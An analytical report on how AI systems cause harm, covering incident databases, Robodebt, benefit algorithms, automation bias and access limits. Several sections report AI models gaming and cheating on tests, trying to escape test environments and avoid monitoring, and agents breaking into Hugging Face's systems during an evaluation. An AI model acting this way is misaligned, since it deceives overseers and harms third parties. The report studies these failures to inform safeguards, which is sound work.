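Pittaras and McGregor show how their labels work on an incident in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator can take the goal, translation, from news reports, along with part of the method, because Facebook had announced that it was moving to neural networks. The annotator then infers the cause, biased and limited training data, from similar incidents and expert knowledge of such systems. The inference is sensible, but nobody outside Facebook had examined the data.

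Annotators work from press reports and mark each label as "known" if they are almost certain of it, or "potential" if they think it probable. In the first 41 incidents, 49 percent of the labels were known and 51 percent were potential, and the average incident had 3.78 technical causes.

The AI Incident Database's page for this scheme, *GMF*, gives later counts. The most common known failure is a failure to generalise, which is roughly what a correlation error produces. It is listed as known in 68 incidents and as potential in another 24. Biased data is listed as known in 39 incidents and as potential in 25. These figures are not shares of all AI failures, because one incident can have several labels and most incidents have none. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the annotators had labelled 188 of the more than 750 incidents.

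Sometimes even the people running a system don't know why it fails. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It cut many people's hours drastically although their health had not changed. Nobody discovered that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy until a lawsuit forced an inspection. These errors had produced wrong results for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. An annotator who read about the cuts before the lawsuit could have suspected a bad objective, biased data or a bug, but could not have told which was the cause.

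### Leaving out ordinary bugs

Yampolskiy left ordinary software bugs off his historical list. This was reasonable, because we learn nothing about artificial intelligence from a misplaced decimal point in a payroll program. But the list that he and Scott published in 2019 contains several failures that look like ordinary bugs, including a typo that made a game's computer-controlled opponent much too easy to beat and a fault in Apple's FaceTime that let people listen in on others. Scott and Yampolskiy argue that such cases are close enough to AI to indicate how it might fail. They add that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing, and quote the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more."

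Ordinary bugs are hard to separate from AI failures even if everybody agrees on what AI is. The reversed sign that made OpenAI's experimental model write obscenities was an ordinary bug, but it had an unusual effect. If the researchers had corrected the sign and kept the same model, it would have gone on writing obscenities. A rule against bugs would exclude this case because of its cause, though its result is the kind that a list of AI failures is meant to record.

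Siva Kumar and colleagues draw a similar line by defining an unintended failure as an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". A program that reads yearly incomes as monthly ones isn't formally correct, so it doesn't clearly fit any of their six kinds of unintended failure. The list suits engineers who want to know what problems machine learning adds to the ones they already have, but anyone who used it to estimate how AI systems do harm would miss most implementation errors.

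Bugs also seem to be missing from catalogues that don't exclude them. The database's page shows the five most common known failures and the five most common potential ones, and none of them is a programming mistake. Yet ordinary mistakes far outnumbered other kinds in the projects that Humbatova and colleagues studied. Perhaps programmers fix most ordinary bugs before they hurt anyone. But reporters can seldom read the code, and the Arkansas case suggests that some bugs are catalogued as other kinds of failure.

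### CSET's two samples

Hoffmann's study for CSET is the best available attempt to estimate what share of recorded harm comes from failing systems. CSET researchers had already examined more than 200 incidents from the database and traced how the use of a system led to harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from the recurring patterns. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. She therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted, and only this sample can be used to estimate percentages.

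Three of the mechanisms are intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks). The table lists the other three, each with one of Hoffmann's examples. The last column, added for this report, assigns each example to one of the four kinds of error.

| Mechanism | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| *AI failure*: the system errs, malfunctions, deteriorates or gives biased results | The Arkansas algorithm miscalculated hours of care | Implementation |
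| *Failure of human oversight*: people who should catch mistakes don't | Staff confirmed software's suspicions of cheating in an English test | Probability |
| *Integration harm*: a working system does damage where people use it | Starbucks' scheduling program gave staff erratic hours | Specification |

In the second example, immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass an English test, and the testing organisation used voice recognition to find people who had sat it for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and this happened with more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas.

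A flag that 97 percent of people receive is almost worthless as evidence. If a share *c* of people cheated and the software caught all of them, cheats would still make up only *c*/0.97 of those flagged. If 20 percent had cheated, that would be 20.6 percent. The staff confirmed more than half, and the flag could not reasonably have been their reason.

In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5 percent) to AI failure, by far the most for any mechanism. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database could be between about 38 and 51 percent. The counts for the six mechanisms don't add up to 200 because one incident can involve several. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether somebody had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one, but both are intentional, so this doesn't affect whether an incident counts as malice or error.

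Hoffmann concludes that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, but she treats doubtful cases as unintentional, which favours that result. Her figure for AI failure depends less on this rule, because most of the doubtful cases could be either harm by design or integration harm.

The 44.5 percent does not measure the share of incidents due to bad code, which could be higher or lower. Starbucks' program set shifts to suit predicted customer traffic and did not account for the staff's need for regular hours. That is a specification error, but Hoffmann counts it as integration harm. Scott and Yampolskiy rate it as negligent and trivially preventable. Adding such cases, and oversight failures like the English test, would raise the figure.

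Some other cases might not count as malfunctions. Hoffmann's most prominent example of an AI failure is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. A difference in the two groups' recorded reoffending rates can produce such a gap by itself, so whether COMPAS malfunctioned depends on which measure of fairness it should have met. The sample supports the claim that much of the recorded harm happens without malice, but it doesn't show that bad code accounts for most of that harm.

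### Reporting, counting and missing uses

The number of incidents in a catalogue is roughly a product of three numbers:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share of those events that get recorded.

If people use AI three times as much and each use becomes half as dangerous, the catalogues will grow 1.5 times as fast even though the technology has become safer. More interest from journalists could produce the same growth. The catalogues measure only the combined effect of use, danger and reporting, so a rising count cannot by itself show that AI systems are getting worse.

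The share of incidents that gets recorded also differs between kinds of harm. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate, such as the misuse of image generators, and probably underrepresents integration harm. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse and 1,000 of harmful scheduling, and newspapers report one in ten of the first and one in fifty of the second. The catalogue will list 100 cases of misuse and 20 of scheduling, so misuse will look five times as common. Of the five entries on the database's home page on 21 September 2026, four involved people using AI tools to stalk, humiliate or attack somebody. In the fifth, an AI system that takes notes for doctors had added a false claim about drug use to an Australian patient's record. Five entries are too few to reveal a trend, but they are the sort of stories newspapers print. If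 Hoffmann is right about the bias, the true share of unintentional harm is higher than in her sample.

Some harm does not happen as a distinct event. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of AI's energy use and students learning less because they rely on AI. Her study does not cover these harms, and most of them will never appear in a catalogue of incidents.

Incidents also vary greatly in size. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and the editors could have treated the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The editors' partial solution for repeated harm is to list a case with the same system, causes and harm as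 a "variant" of the first. The 100 agencies with the same faulty program might then appear as one incident with 99 variants.

A cause's share of incidents can be very different from its share of harm. Suppose a catalogue has nine cases in which somebody made a humiliating fake image of one person, and one in which a benefit program wrongly accused 30,000 people. Ninety percent of the incidents are malicious, but more than 99.9 percent of the people harmed are victims of bad code. Hoffmann counts incidents, and nobody could easily weight them by harm, because press reports often don't include the number of people a system affected.

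The catalogues also don't record how many times each system was used. Suppose newspapers report 20 wrongful suspensions by a program that decides a million claims a year, and five by a program that decides 10,000. The first program's rate is 2 in 100,000 and the second's is 50 in 100,000, so a claimant is 25 times as likely to be harmed by the second, even though the first has four times as many reports.

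Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from closed test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers only recent months, but it is more than ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

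The two numbers count different things. Mills's includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of an experiment that offered no other way to complete the task. Whether such an attempt belongs in the database depends on how a near miss is defined. A car that runs a red light and hits nobody counts as one. An unprovoked escape attempt that only a firewall stopped probably should too, but probably not one made in a test designed to provoke it.

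The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many episodes. If models misbehaved in 4 percent of 500,000 runs, there would be 20,000 episodes to investigate. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests, it published both the number of runs and the number of break-ins, so anyone can work out the rate. A catalogue built from news reports doesn't include the total number of decisions made by the systems that determine people's benefits, visas or hours of care, so readers can't use it to work out how often those systems fail.

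## Whether harm grows with the functions entrusted to a system

A rising number of incidents can't by itself show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Yampolskiy (2018) nevertheless forecast in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* that failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious. He considered the failures of narrow systems, which do one kind of task, comparable to ordinary security breaches. But he argued that a single failure of a system far more intelligent than people could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

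This forecast concerns *capability*, or what a system can do, which can differ widely from what people entrust it to do. Michigan's MiDAS could do little more than compare records and divide a quarter's wages by 13, but the state let it find people guilty of fraud. A modern language model that drafts letters for an official to correct is far more capable but would be unlikely to do as much damage. Because people give more work to systems that do it well, it is easy to mistake evidence about capability for evidence about entrusted functions.

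The case for expecting more harm from more functions rests on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Functions interact, so adding them multiplies the combinations that somebody has to get right. Stronger systems find more of the mistakes that remain. An error does more harm when the system that makes it has more reach and authority. And people check less as they automate more.

### How functions interact

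Two functions that each work correctly can still fail in combination, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of functions. Because *n* functions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, going from 5 functions to 50 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 1,225.

Suppose the benefits agency's system changes claimants' addresses and also suspends anyone who leaves a letter unanswered for 14 days. It processes address changes at the end of each month, which is soon enough for the monthly payment notice. A claimant who reports a move on the 3rd will miss a letter sent to her old address on the 5th, and the system will stop her payments on the 19th. Both functions meet their specifications, but nobody specified how they should work together. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a similar example from maintenance work. A search tool retrieves an outdated procedure,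 a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed by itself.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in programs written by AI agents. Its 30 tasks range from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that exercised one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. Among the worst results (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two scores widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In tasks of more than 25,000 lines, this gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

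Zhao and colleagues think that the connections inside a program multiply much faster than the tests of its features. This fits their tasks, in which the small programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the large ones 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, so the large programs had about a ninth as many tests per line. Some of the widening in the gap may therefore come from having too few tests, which a developer could fix. Size also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

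Good design removes most of the pairs of functions that engineers have to check. Fifty functions make 1,225 pairs. If engineers divide them into ten modules of five, and each module communicates with the others only through one fixed channel, they have to check 10 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 145 in total. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their larger tasks were easier to break down for this reason.

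Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of interactions to check only while the modules stay separate, and two modules that read the same address file are not separate. Agents weaken the separation further. NIST points out that running code gives an agent a highly flexible way to act on its surroundings, and many new, unintended ways to solve a task. A designer can list the pairs among 50 fixed functions but not all the programs an agent might write to connect them.

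### What stronger systems find

A flaw in an objective does no harm until a system finds it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger systems find more of these flaws. They trained programs of different sizes in four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game), using nine rewards that each differed from the real purpose. The largest programs had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, the programs served the real purpose less well as their scores improved. In four of those five, the decline was sudden and came once the programs passed a certain size.

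In one traffic simulation, a program controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. It was meant to shorten the average journey, but it was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small programs let their cars join, which slowed the others slightly. Larger programs kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If all 20 drive at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If the two stay stopped and the other 18 drive at 60 km/h, the average rises to 54 km/h, but two cars never arrive. The small programs behaved well, so nobody could have predicted this by watching them.

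Greater capability did not always make results worse. In the video game, a program rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as it grew larger, and its ordinary game score also rose. These programs also learned a single task from scratch, without any knowledge of what commuters want. Language models have some of that knowledge, so greater capability might help them respect a purpose as well as get around it. Rogero collected studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 and found that their results conflict on which effect is stronger.

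Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests by Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool and a model of its own called Composer. The tasks were real bugs that people had already fixed, so a model could often find the answer on the web or in the project's history. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had copied a known fix in 63 percent of its successful repairs. Cursor then cut off both sources and ran the tests again. These are some of the results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

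| Model and effort setting | Score with open access | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.1% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 7.5 |

Newer Claude models depended more on looking up published fixes, and Opus 4.8 depended on them most at its highest effort. But the GPT models showed no such increase, and Composer lost nearly as much as Opus 4.8 despite a much lower score. On the first benchmark, Composer lost 20.7 points, more than any other model. The company that published this figure makes Composer and had no commercial reason to report it, so it probably reported it honestly. A sensible programmer would also look up a published fix outside a test, so the experiment partly measures resourcefulness.

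In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cheating also varied widely with the kind of task. With one altered test per problem, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of problems from large software projects and 2.9 percent of short puzzles.

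SpecBench suggests the opposite, since more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. The contradiction may come mostly from how the two benchmarks measure cheating. Zhao and colleagues count any failure on the hidden tests as a sign of reward hacking, so a weak model looks dishonest when it merely can't build a large program. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, which can hide a weak model's failed attempts. Neither benchmark separates a model's willingness to cheat from its programming ability.

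OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was so willing and able to cheat on test tasks that METR (2026) considered none of its estimates of the model's *time horizon* robust. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

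Newer models don't simply continue the trend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 percent of tests across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's newer flagship had the lowest rate, which suggests that capability alone doesn't drive reward hacking.

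The 0.8 percent could also mean that the model has learned to avoid detection, and the published results can't rule this out. METR had found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse things. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, in case that model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. Still, the simplest explanation of all these studies is that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, as Rogero also concludes, and that a developer's training strongly affects how often they use them. This supports Yampolskiy's forecast about seriousness better than his forecast about frequency.

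### The price of an error

The harm that a system does in a day is roughly a product of four numbers:

daily harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors uncaught × cost of an uncaught error.

Suppose an organisation starts with a small system and then, because it works well, replaces it with a better one that has more to do:

| | Small system | Large system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 1,000 | 100,000 | × 100 |
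| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% | ÷ 10 |
| Share of errors uncaught | 10% | 50% | × 5 |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $100 | $10,000 | × 100 |
| Daily harm | $100 | $500,000 | × 5,000 |

The large system makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision but does 5,000 times as much harm. If only the error rate had changed, daily harm would have fallen from $100 to $10. To bring daily harm back to $100 through accuracy alone, engineers would have to cut the large system's error rate to one in five million.

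The comparison is a little unfair because the large system also does 100 times as much useful work. Harm per decision rises from 10 cents to $5, a factor of 50. The formula also leaves out what would happen without the system. If human officials made the same 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 1 percent and the other figures unchanged, they would do $5 million of harm a day, and the machine would be a great improvement. The calculation shows only that harm does not necessarily fall when the error rate does.

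Harm grows with the authority given to a system. If a facial recognition program suggests the wrong name to a detective, it wastes her time, but if she makes an arrest on that basis, the wrong person goes to jail. Hoffmann counts at least eleven wrongful arrests of this kind in the AI Incident Database.

Entrusting a system with more functions can cause harm even if it makes no error that an engineer would recognise. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. According to an evaluation that Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had phoned for help and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. If the alerts had gone to an analyst instead of prompting dispatches, the system could have been just as accurate without taking patrol cars away from those callers.

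### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on these models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early reports said that the agents were looking for the answers to the problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to hide earlier cheating, but in both accounts the agents were trying to score well on the test.

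The agents turned to a message board when they were stuck. Of the problems they discussed there, 93 percent came from the hardest 22 percent of the set, so a hard problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how the test awarded marks. They found that an agent that could not solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the test caught it cheating, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which drew on a later Fortune report. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes.

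If success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, a system that can't succeed honestly raises its expected score by cheating, however small the chance of going unnoticed. A penalty for detected cheating would discourage this, just as a penalty for wrong answers discourages a language model from guessing. If detected cheating scored −3, cheating would raise the expected score only when it had more than a 75 percent chance of going unnoticed. Alternatively, the test could give 0.2 points for honestly admitting failure, and that chance would then have to be above 20 percent.

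An apparent insider's account quoted in the newsletter EHO Musings complicates this reading. According to the account, OpenAI's internal scoring program differed from the published one and did not check whether an agent had used the proper solution. The agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". If so, they were responding to a rule they wrongly believed was in use, and changing the scoring of that one test would not have stopped them. The belief that scores matter above all must then have come from training, as it presumably did in METR's tests of o3. An Anthropic experiment described in Financiarul makes this plausible. A model that had been repeatedly rewarded for shortcuts reportedly went on to attack systems outside its assignment in a cybersecurity exercise to get the right answers.

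A scoring fault alone would have given OpenAI a misleading test result, but the damage to another company also required access. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym, told Doan and Anderson (*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*) that models had cheated on it before but had stayed inside the test environment and the files provided. "But this time, it was going into the infrastructure of a third party," he said.

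He's comparison does not separate access from capability, because the models were also stronger than their predecessors. Fortune (2026) reported in July that one of the two models OpenAI had named was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated so much in METR's tests a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased model of comparable scale and adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. A weaker model with the same access and bad incentive might have tried the attack and failed. So the incident is good evidence that access turns a scoring fault into harm, but not that capability is irrelevant.

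### When people stop checking

In the worked example, the share of errors that nobody caught rose from 10 to 50 percent. A heavier workload can cause such a rise even if nobody becomes careless. An official who reviews 50 decisions in an eight-hour day has almost ten minutes for each, but one who reviews 1,000 has less than half a minute. A more accurate system also gives reviewers less practice at finding errors. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 a day finds about one error a day. At 0.1 percent, she finds one every two working weeks, and it becomes hard to keep looking.

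*Automation bias* is the tendency to take a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. The US road safety regulator uses the related term "automation complacency" to describe drivers who trust a driver-assistance system too much and stop watching the road. Hoffmann reports that in many of the crashes the regulator investigated, the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second.

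The best-documented case is a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her correctly as a pedestrian, because its makers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. To avoid braking for false alarms, the engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. Preventing a crash then depended on the operator, who was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators, including its lack of measures against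 complacency, as a contributing cause.

The Uber crash supports the claim about human checking, but it fits less well with the larger argument that harm grows with the functions entrusted to a system. Taking a function away from a machine doesn't make anyone safer if the person who takes it over isn't ready. Uber's engineers had taken a function from Volvo's braking system and given it to a person who was badly placed to perform it.

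Sometimes a reviewer sees the error and still lets it through. NarxCare, a program used in the United States, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann describes doctors who follow the score because they are afraid of losing their licences, so some chronic pain patients can't get the drugs they need. Giving these doctors more time to review each patient would make no difference.

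Training the reviewers may not solve the problem. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it too much, while people who knew more distrusted it so much that their decisions were less accurate. Explaining a program's output sometimes makes these biases worse. The benefits agency could at least measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. If it slipped 50 files with known mistakes into a reviewer's pile and she found 30, it would know that she misses about 40 percent.

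Developers increasingly use AI systems as reviewers because no staff could read everything. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and leave much of the monitoring to other models. These monitoring models do worse as the work gets harder. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, models that looked for cheating caught 86–89 percent of it in short puzzles but only 42–65 percent in large software projects. The share they missed therefore rose from 11–14 percent to 35–58 percent, about as steeply as in the invented worked example.

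Weaker checking has a limited effect by itself, however. If reviewers miss 10 percent of errors at first, the worst they can do is miss all of them, which is ten times as many. In the example, the error rate also fell tenfold, so even reviewers who caught nothing would only have cancelled the improvement. The danger is that people will add functions because they assume somebody is still checking. An agency that would never let a program stop payments by itself may allow it if an official signs each decision, and then give the official 1,000 decisions to sign, too many to check carefully.

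### Capability, context and driverless cars

The strongest evidence against Yampolskiy's forecast is Hoffmann's finding that harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. She concludes that a system's context and governance matter more. She objects in particular to policies that use computing power to decide which systems need attention, and no such policy would have covered Michigan's program.

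Hoffmann's finding counts against capability as an explanation, but not against entrusted functions, which are a large part of what she means by context. The evidence is also weaker than the word "correlates" implies, because she infers the pattern from the variety of recorded cases. Simple programs have had decades to cause harm, while agents that can break into another company's servers are very new. Pan, Hong and Xie refuse to calculate failure rates from incident reports because the reports leave out how much each system was used. Hoffmann's study also appeared in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

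Driverless cars are hard to reconcile with the view that harm must grow with the functions entrusted to a system. Few tasks are as dangerous as driving in a city, and the companies have handed over all of it. They also know how far their cars have driven, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The researchers work for the company, and serious crashes are so rare that the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is large.

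At that rate, moving a mile of travel from a human driver to one of these cars removes most of the risk. Total harm would rise only if cheap taxis led people to travel nearly seven times as far (1/0.15). A machine can therefore reduce harm by taking over a dangerous function, provided that it does the job much better than the people it replaces and that somebody has measured this. The agency's program has passed no such test. Waymo's cars also don't rely on a bored person in the driver's seat, which may be one reason a car that does all of the driving can have a better safety record than one that does most of it.

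### Limits on access

A developer can also limit a system's functions without making it less capable, by restricting what it can reach. Zhong and colleagues tried this with their altered tests. When they hid the tests from the models, cheating fell to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on versions of the problems with unaltered tests. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. This restriction curbed cheating well in Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well in models that had other methods, such as writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

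Letting the models stop and ask for a human also reduced cheating, from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3, though Opus 4.1's rate hardly changed. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on the short puzzles from 92 percent to 1, but o3 still cheated on 33 percent of them. Unlike a read-only file, both measures depend on the model's cooperation.

Pan, Hong and Xie conclude from this difference that an organisation should describe an agent's work as carefully as it would for a junior employee, but restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account on a computer network, with controls that the agent can't waive. The controls have to be thorough because agents look for gaps in them. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching the website GitHub, the agents tried others.

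Thorough controls are burdensome. The most reliable one is to physically disconnect the computers from the internet. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that staff would then practically have to work inside the data centres, and he was unsure whether the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whom Financiarul also quotes, argues that models need the internet, hundreds of tools and the ability to run their own code to learn real work. Thousands of researchers change these arrangements all the time, and any change can create a security hole. The version that customers use would stay connected in any case.

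The benefits agency has a cheaper option because it knows roughly how often it should need to suspend payments. It handles about 400 claims on a working day and might rightly suspend five payments. If the program can suspend no more than ten a day without an official's signature, a faulty update that tries to suspend every claimant's payments will affect ten families instead of 400 before somebody has to look. The limit works even if nobody knows the program's error rate, but it doesn't prevent harm from smaller faults. A program that wrongly suspended payments to two families a day could stay under the limit all year and cut off 500 families.

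## Whether the code is to blame

One view is that harm from AI is a programming problem, and that talk of machines doing wrong only distracts from the people who made them. If a benefits program wrongly accuses people, the cause is how somebody chose its objective, wrote its code, collected its training data or set its threshold, not ill will in the program. An investigator can in principle find out who was responsible, and engineers can then correct the defect. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that AI is "just a piece of software" and that "Some human person has to be responsible".

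Kropp had a practical reason for saying so. In an experiment, managers looked for mistakes that researchers had planted in a document. Managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts caught 16 percent fewer mistakes when the researchers described the author as an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool".

Many of the cases so far fit this view. The hospitals' algorithm improved when researchers changed what it predicted, and Claude's answers recovered when Anthropic corrected its servers. But in those cases the people who could fix the defect wanted to fix it once they knew about it, whereas the officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme left its defect in place for more than four years.

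### Dividing by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a yearly total. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided a person's yearly earnings by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked her to show that she had not under-reported, and if she couldn't, it demanded the money back.

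Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits. If the benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these figures are invented), the program would calculate that she was entitled to only A$150 a fortnight and owed 13 × 450 = A$5,850. The same calculation would be right for somebody who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it. No programmer could have told the two people apart from their yearly totals alone, because the totals are the same.

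According to a passage of the official inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had given, which was not always a full year. If the employer had given exact dates, the woman's average would be A$2,000 for the fortnights she worked, and she would owe nothing. The method still gave wrong results for people whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who later analysed the data for the inquiry, told ANU Reporter that he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

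Officials knew of a more basic problem before the scheme began, because the Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, but an official had misled the investigation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme carried on. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after its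 own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke the law.

By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, citing the inquiry, puts the net cost to the state at A$565 million, whereas early estimates had suggested it would save A$1.5 billion. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that those who gave evidence included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

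### Who could have repaired it

Averaging was a specification error, much like the one in Michigan's MiDAS. The government meant to recover overpayments, but the rule it gave the program identified many that did not exist. No engineer could have fixed this by editing a line of code, because a correct program would have needed each person's earnings for each fortnight. Getting those figures meant collecting payslips, and the scheme was expected to save money because it left that work to the people accused.

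The program made the harm worse. The inquiry's report, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, found that removing people from the process "was a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the report's description of fixed rules that the system could not depart from. If an official had needed two hours for each case, 20,000 notices a week would have occupied 1,000 full-time staff. Some of them would probably have noticed that the debts made no sense, though they might not have been able to stop the scheme.

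The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) focused its 57 recommendations mainly on the institutions. Two deal specifically with automated decisions. They call for a consistent legal framework, with rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and for a body to audit such systems. Thirteen concern government lawyers. Another would require any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law to go to Cabinet with the proposal. That requirement might have stopped Robodebt before anybody wrote the program.

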